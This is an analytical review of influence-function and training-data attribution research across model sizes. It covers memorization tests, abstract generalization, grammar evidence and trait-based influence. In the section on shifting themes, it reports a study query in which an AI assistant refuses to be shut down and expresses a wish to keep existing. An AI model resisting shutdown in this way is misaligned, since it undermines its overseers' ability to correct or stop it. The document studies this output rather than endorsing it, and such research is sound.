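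Memorized documents may also be harder for gradient methods to find in larger models. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models fit all of their training data more closely. Their average loss is therefore closer to their loss on memorized passages, which makes memorization harder to predict from loss alone. A document's gradient also shrinks as the model assigns the document a higher probability, the same effect that distorts the tail-patch test. If a small model gives the tokens of a memorized passage a probability of 0.9 and a larger model gives them 0.99, the passage's gradient at the output layer is about ten times smaller in the larger model. Documents that the larger model still predicts badly have larger gradients and can outrank the memorized passage. The inverse Hessian may compensate for some of this, but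 no published experiment has measured the effect across model sizes.

### A planted-copy experiment

Dagli and colleagues also used their planted mathematics problems to test whether attribution methods can find memorized text. They fine-tuned their half-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on about 20 million tokens of web text. They added 100 copies each of 22, 45 or 68 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, to this text. For each number of problems, they trained three models with different random seeds.

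The models solved 82–90% of the planted problems but only 10–12% of the held-out problems, about the same as the original model. This gap of more than 70 percentage points measures the joint influence of a problem's 100 copies, and a good attribution method should have little trouble detecting an effect that large.

For each planted problem, the researchers checked whether its copy had one of the 100 highest or 100 lowest scores in the corpus. Random scores would put it there about 1.1% of the time. LoGRA, which uses compressed gradients, put the copy there for 62.1% of the problems. At least one of LoGRA and STRIDE, the researchers' own method, did so for 74.2%.

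The rise is less impressive than it looks. STRIDE alone found 32.6%. If the two methods' successes were independent, together they would find 1 − (0.379 × 0.674), or 74.5%, almost exactly the result. So the methods do pick up different copies, but combining them doubles the number of documents an auditor has to inspect, and checking 200 scores at each end of LoGRA's list instead of 100 might also have raised its recall. The percentages for LoGRA alone and for the combination come from different sets of models, nine and seven respectively.

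Counting the lowest scores as successes is a more serious problem. Dagli and colleagues break down the results for one model with 45 planted problems. LoGRA put the copy near the top of its ranking for 15 of them. For 12 others it gave the copy a large negative score, which would mean that training on the problem made the model worse at it. For the remaining 18, the score was close to zero. A user who looked for copies at the top of the ranking, where helpful documents should be according to the theory, would have found a third of them. STRIDE never gives a negative score, and its 100 lowest scores are all exactly zero, so some of the copies counted as found are ones to which it assigned no influence.

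AirRep, a text search, does far better on the same task, with 91.9% of the copies in its top ten results and the copy usually ranked first. But it found copies of problems the model had not memorized at least as often as copies of memorized ones, so the researchers treat it only as a control.

They did not report the same breakdown for LoGRA and STRIDE, although it would be a more informative test than recall alone. A method that measures influence should give high scores to copies of memorized problems and lower scores to copies of problems the model failed to learn. If its recall were equal in the two groups, as AirRep's is, the method would be detecting matching text, with more computation than a direct text search needs.

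The experiment also covers only the easiest kind of recitation, because each problem appeared 100 times in a corpus small enough for the model to memorize outright, and the query was the same text as the source. LoGRA's misses under these conditions are a bad sign for texts that appear once among the trillions of tokens in a frontier model's training data. A stricter version would plant passages with 1, 10 and 100 copies, retrain without each group of copies, and compare the resulting drop in each passage's probability with the sum of its copies' scores. Fine-tuning half-billion-parameter models on 20 million tokens takes little compute, so a university could run this version, and a developer could repeat it at several model sizes to test whether the scores of memorized documents shrink as models grow.

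## Abstract generalization in larger models

If researchers plant a passage in the training data and the model repeats it, they know which document an attribution method should find. Most outputs of a large model have no matching passage in the training data. When a model defends an opinion, solves an equation or plays a character, its output may depend on documents that share an idea with it but few of its words. Nobody can list those documents in advance, and small models may not rely on them at all.

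### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues ran the same queries on models of different sizes and read the training sequences with the highest influence. The top sequences for the 810-million-parameter model mostly shared short strings of words with the query, while those for the 52-billion-parameter model shared its theme.

In one query, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would like to continue existing and learning. The smaller model's top 20 sequences all shared a few words with this reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little or no connection to it in meaning. One described Anglican churches in colonial America. The larger model's top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Its second was about a man near death in a desert.

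The same sequences appear with their scores for three other queries. A score of 1 means the influence function predicts that adding a copy of the sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the query by about 2.7.

| Query | Sequence at 810 million parameters | Score | Sequence at 52 billion parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant rejects a trade between helpfulness and harmlessness | Comment on parody that contains "race to the bottom", a phrase in the query | 0.681 | Article on designing goals for AI agents | 0.126 |
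| A joke answer about Canada's prime minister that mentions the band Nickelback | Post about Nickelback's Grammy nomination | 2.570 | Satire about Brexit on a Scottish island | 0.096 |
| "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index" | Economics text that names the index | 0.122 | Economics text that names the index | 0.055 |

The inflation query is an exception to the pattern. For simple factual queries, the top 100 sequences often contained the fact at every model size.

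The scores also fall with size, by factors of about 5, 27 and 2. Some of the queries came from an assistant built on a larger model than any of the four. The smallest model probably had a higher loss on those replies than the larger ones did, and a higher loss usually produces larger gradients and scores. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger models spread influence over more documents.

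The evidence for the shift is thin. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) reports that this and similar studies used fewer than 100 queries. Grosse and colleagues present the shift as a qualitative observation, so it rests on reading examples, and a reader can often find a theme that connects two texts. Nobody retrained the 52-billion-parameter model without the Hal scene to check whether the scene affected its output.

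If the shift is real, small models would be less reliable proxies for large ones. A small proxy would attribute the joke about Canada to a post about Nickelback, while the large model may have learned to write such jokes from satire. Keyword filters would also miss more of the influential documents as models grow, and Grosse and colleagues warn that such filtering would hide some of the most interesting influence. They found the most abstract patterns in the middle layers, so scoring only the last layer to save compute would favour documents that share words with the query.

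"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (Grosse et al., 2023) reports that influence becomes less sensitive to style and language as models grow. However, it remained very sensitive to word order. A training sequence had a significant score only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. For the prompt "The capital of Australia is" and the completion "Canberra", a page that says "Canberra is the capital of Australia" could therefore score close to zero.

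### Reasoning questions and factual questions

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, that had trained on the same data. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope between two points for both. To save compute, they scored only a sample of five million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens.

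A document that helped a model with one slope question tended to help it with others that used different numbers. The same held for most of the other mathematical tasks. Documents' scores were mostly uncorrelated across different factual questions, and across control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. The researchers conclude that the models learned procedures from these documents. Pages that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or as a formula, appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions on the smaller model and for all 20 on the larger one.

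Worked answers to the mathematical questions almost never ranked high. The researchers found the answer among the top 500 documents for two of the 7-billion-parameter model's questions and for none of the larger model's. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, however, they found documents in the sample that contained the answer to one of the steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but ranked outside the top 500.

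For factual questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents 55% of the time on the smaller model and 30% on the larger one. This drop is not good evidence of an effect of size, because only 16 of the 40 questions were used for both models. The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as what year Yale's Beinecke Library opened.

Obscure facts are also easy to miss in a sample. If the full corpus had a trillion tokens, the sample would cover 0.25% of it, and a fact stated in 100 documents would have a 22% chance of appearing in the sample. The researchers acknowledge that sampling could also affect the mathematical results if the models learned from rare documents outside the sample. They think this is unlikely for arithmetic on small numbers because the top-ranked documents were relevant and the scores correlated across questions.

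Individual documents had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, relative to the loss on the answer. This suggests that reasoning depends on many weak sources. On the 35-billion-parameter model, however, the top-ranked documents held a larger share of the total positive influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones. The researchers caution that noise may explain this concentration. For the question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was irrelevant. The researchers also found 20 documents that explain how to calculate a slope, of which 18 appeared in the smaller model's top 100 lists but only 8 in the larger model's.

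The low scores for mathematical answers could also come from the method. Ruis and colleagues, like Grosse and colleagues, held attention fixed, and other research suggests that some forms of reasoning happen in the attention layers. They checked influence functions by retraining a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the highest-ranked fine-tuning examples lowered its accuracy more than removing random ones. They could not run that check on pretraining data.

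Averaging document scores over many related questions should give more reliable rankings. If the scores for two slope questions correlate at 0.3, the average scores from 20 questions should correlate at about 0.9 with the average scores from 20 others. An auditor could therefore use averages to find where a model learned a skill, though they would not explain any single answer.

### Passages that state a fact

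Chang and colleagues trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on a 160-billion-token web corpus. For the largest model, they scored all 365 million passages, rather than a sample, against 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, rescales each gradient with statistics from the optimizer, compresses it to 65,536 numbers, applies an approximate inverse Hessian and scales the result to length one. The approximate Hessian also uses gradients from the queries, which reduces the weight of features that all the queries share, such as their sentence template.

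The next table compares TrackStar with keyword search (BM25) and with Gecko, a search that compares learned representations of texts. The middle column gives the share of facts that a language model judged to be stated or implied by at least one of the top ten passages.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Tail-patch score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
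| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| TrackStar without the inverse Hessian | 39.3% | 1.95 |

Text search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that support a fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the fact's probability more. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the sentences that the dataset lists as stating the fact had a tail-patch score of 0.52, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

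Chang and colleagues conclude that the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most influence the model. The tail-patch test supports this only weakly, because it underrates text the model has already learned from and favours methods that, like TrackStar, use the finished model's gradients. Chang and colleagues suspect that TrackStar's rankings also underrate such text, because TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts than for moderately common ones.

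The passages TrackStar found give some clues about how the model guesses. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about another man called Alemayehu. The model correctly answered Addis Ababa, which it may have inferred from the first name. Other passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast listing retrieved for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

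TrackStar ranked supporting passages higher as the models grew and trained for longer. Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact. But the averages include facts that a model gets wrong, and the share of facts answered correctly in the wider dataset rose from 16% for the smallest model to 32% for the largest. Supporting passages may therefore rank higher partly because larger models know more of the facts. Compression may have hidden some of the improvement, because TrackStar's results had begun to level off at a compressed size of 65,536 numbers for the two smaller models but not for the largest.

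The study also measured how much a small candidate pool inflates a method's score. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a supporting passage always comes first, was 0.401 with about 300 candidates per fact and 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences.

### Do the findings conflict?

Grosse and colleagues found that larger models rely less on texts that share words with the query. Chang and colleagues found that larger models rely more on passages that state the fact, which usually share many words with the query. However, Chang and colleagues used only factual prompts, such as asking which country a college is in, while the clearest shifts in the Grosse study came from role-play, opinions and jokes, where no single passage could state the answer.

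The results may have a common cause. A small model's output on either kind of query may depend on superficial associations, such as a shared first name or a phrase like "race to the bottom". A larger model may learn from what a text means. Its answer to a factual prompt would then depend on texts that state the fact, and a joke would depend on other satire.

The two studies still differ slightly on factual queries, since Grosse and colleagues found the needed information near the top of the ranking at every model size. But their smallest model was about as large as Chang and colleagues' middle one, and they looked for the fact anywhere in the top 100, which would hide an improvement from tenth place to second. An auditor could test the explanation by running both kinds of query on one family of models, with the same method and corpus.

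### Grammar learned from related sentences

There is no retraining test for facts and jokes at these scales, but there is one for grammar in a small model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* studied 15 grammatical phenomena in models with 67 million parameters. One is reflexive pronoun agreement, as in "The actresses who thought about Alice healed themselves". A model passes if it gives this sentence a higher probability than the version ending in "herself".

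For each phenomenon, the researchers averaged the loss over several hundred such pairs and ranked 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by their influence on that average. They used hand-written rules to identify direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the construction itself (in the example above, a reflexive whose subject contains a relative clause). A sentence in which television presenters "portray themselves" has the reflexive but not the clause, so it counts as indirect evidence.

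The next table gives the share of direct evidence at different depths of the ranking for four of the phenomena.

| Phenomenon | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Top 60,000 | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there is" or "there are" | 90% | 61% | 15% | 1.2% |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 66% | 54% | 15% | 2.8% |
| Passive verbs | 29% | 29% | 13% | 4.3% |
| Reflexives with a relative clause in the subject | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

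Direct evidence was overrepresented near the top of the rankings, but it made up more than half of the top 100 for only four of the 15 phenomena. It never exceeded 34% of the top 60,000.

The researchers then removed the 60,000 most influential indirect sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained. For all 15 phenomena and all five starting models, accuracy on new sentence pairs fell more than it did after removing similar random sentences. The median difference was about 12 percentage points, and the largest was 44. Removing the indirect sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points, so the removed sentences were not just generally useful ones.

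This is the strongest evidence here that influence functions can find weak, indirect sources, but it has limits. Some sentences counted as indirect do contain the construction, but in words the rules don't list, and the researchers didn't check a sample by hand. The models also trained for 40 epochs on a small corpus, unlike a frontier model. The test shows that the top 60,000 sentences matter as a group, but the researchers say it doesn't show that the scores predict how much accuracy will fall.

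A test that counts direct evidence would have led to the opposite conclusion, that the method fails. For reflexives with a relative clause in the subject, only about one of the top 100 sentences was direct evidence. Chang and colleagues' count of supporting passages has the same weakness, since a passage that mentions only a birthplace can teach a model to guess a native language. If Grosse and colleagues are right about word order, text search also gets credit under this count for finding "Canberra is the capital of Australia", a sentence that might not have helped the model complete the query at all. *Under the Influence* also found that influential examples are relevant on average but don't always contain the property being studied.

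### When the loss measures the wrong thing

Attribution results can also look poor because of the query. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Influence* that the standard method looks for documents that make one exact text more probable, whereas an auditor may care about a trait such as malice. Suppose a reply has a total loss of 60, and only 5 of that comes from the words that make it malicious. Documents that reduce the other 55 can dominate the ranking, and they would be correct results for that query.

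Their method uses a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil". It replaces the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of the activation along that direction, and keeps the inverse Hessian and the training gradients. The researchers fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice. One model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. When the researchers grouped the influential training examples by topic, loss-based influence ranked generic topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food highest, while influence on the "evil" direction ranked conspiracy theories, crime and slavery highest.

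Retraining without the examples that the second ranking placed highest reduced the malicious behaviour more than retraining without those ranked highest by loss-based influence, on all four datasets and for both traits tested. The difference was smaller on a real set of human-written conversations, where loss-based influence did slightly better when only a very small share of the data was kept, though within the margin of error. The best result there came from a much simpler filter that measures how strongly each example activates the trait direction. A model trained on the 5% of the data it kept matched one trained on the full dataset on a test of conversation skills, with about a third of the harmfulness score.

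These tests covered only fine-tuning data and models of similar size, so they don't show whether the gap between the two rankings grows with scale. But the longer and more varied the outputs, the more the loss can reflect things other than the trait. The accuracy of loss-based influence on short passages may therefore be of little use to an auditor, even if the method predicts the loss perfectly.

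### Adding up many weak sources

Grosse and colleagues found that scores above 0.1 were rare on the 52-billion-parameter model. Ten sequences at 0.1 would total 1, much less than the total loss on a typical completion. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences, or 50,000 in a scan of five million, held 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. An auditor who reads the top ten sees a tiny part of the evidence, and that part may be unrepresentative. In the grammar study, 90% of the top 100 sentences for "there is" were direct evidence, but 85% of the top 60,000 were indirect.

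Summing the scores of all the documents might solve this, but only if their effects are additive. Suppose a model learns a skill from 10,000 equally useful documents, and its loss on a query is 100/√n when the corpus contains n of them. The loss with all 10,000 is 1. Removing one document raises the loss by about 0.00005, so each document has a score of about 0.00005.

| Documents removed | Rise in loss predicted by adding scores | Actual rise |
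|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 9,900 | 0.50 | 9.0 |

The sum of the individual scores is accurate for small removals but badly wrong for large ones, because the remaining documents can compensate at first but not indefinitely. The sum would therefore mislead a developer about whether filtering out almost every document of this type would remove the skill, even if each score is accurate.

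The LDS would not detect this failure. A random half of the corpus contains about 5,000 of the relevant documents, give or take 50, so every retrained model has almost the same skill, and the loss varies between subsets by only about 0.007. If retraining noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, λ is 200, and even a perfect method would get an LDS of only 0.16 with five seeds. If a fact instead depends on one document whose removal raises the loss by 1, the same noise gives a λ of 0.04, and a perfect method would get an LDS of almost 1.

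A falling LDS on larger models could therefore mean only that more of their outputs depend on many weak sources. Removing the top-ranked documents as a group, as the grammar study did, avoids this problem because it changes the amount of relevant data far more than random sampling does. Removing groups of different sizes would also show at what size the summed scores stop predicting the result. The grammar study tried groups of 20,000 and 60,000 sentences, and a developer could run the same comparison on a model of a few billion parameters with a few dozen retrainings per skill.
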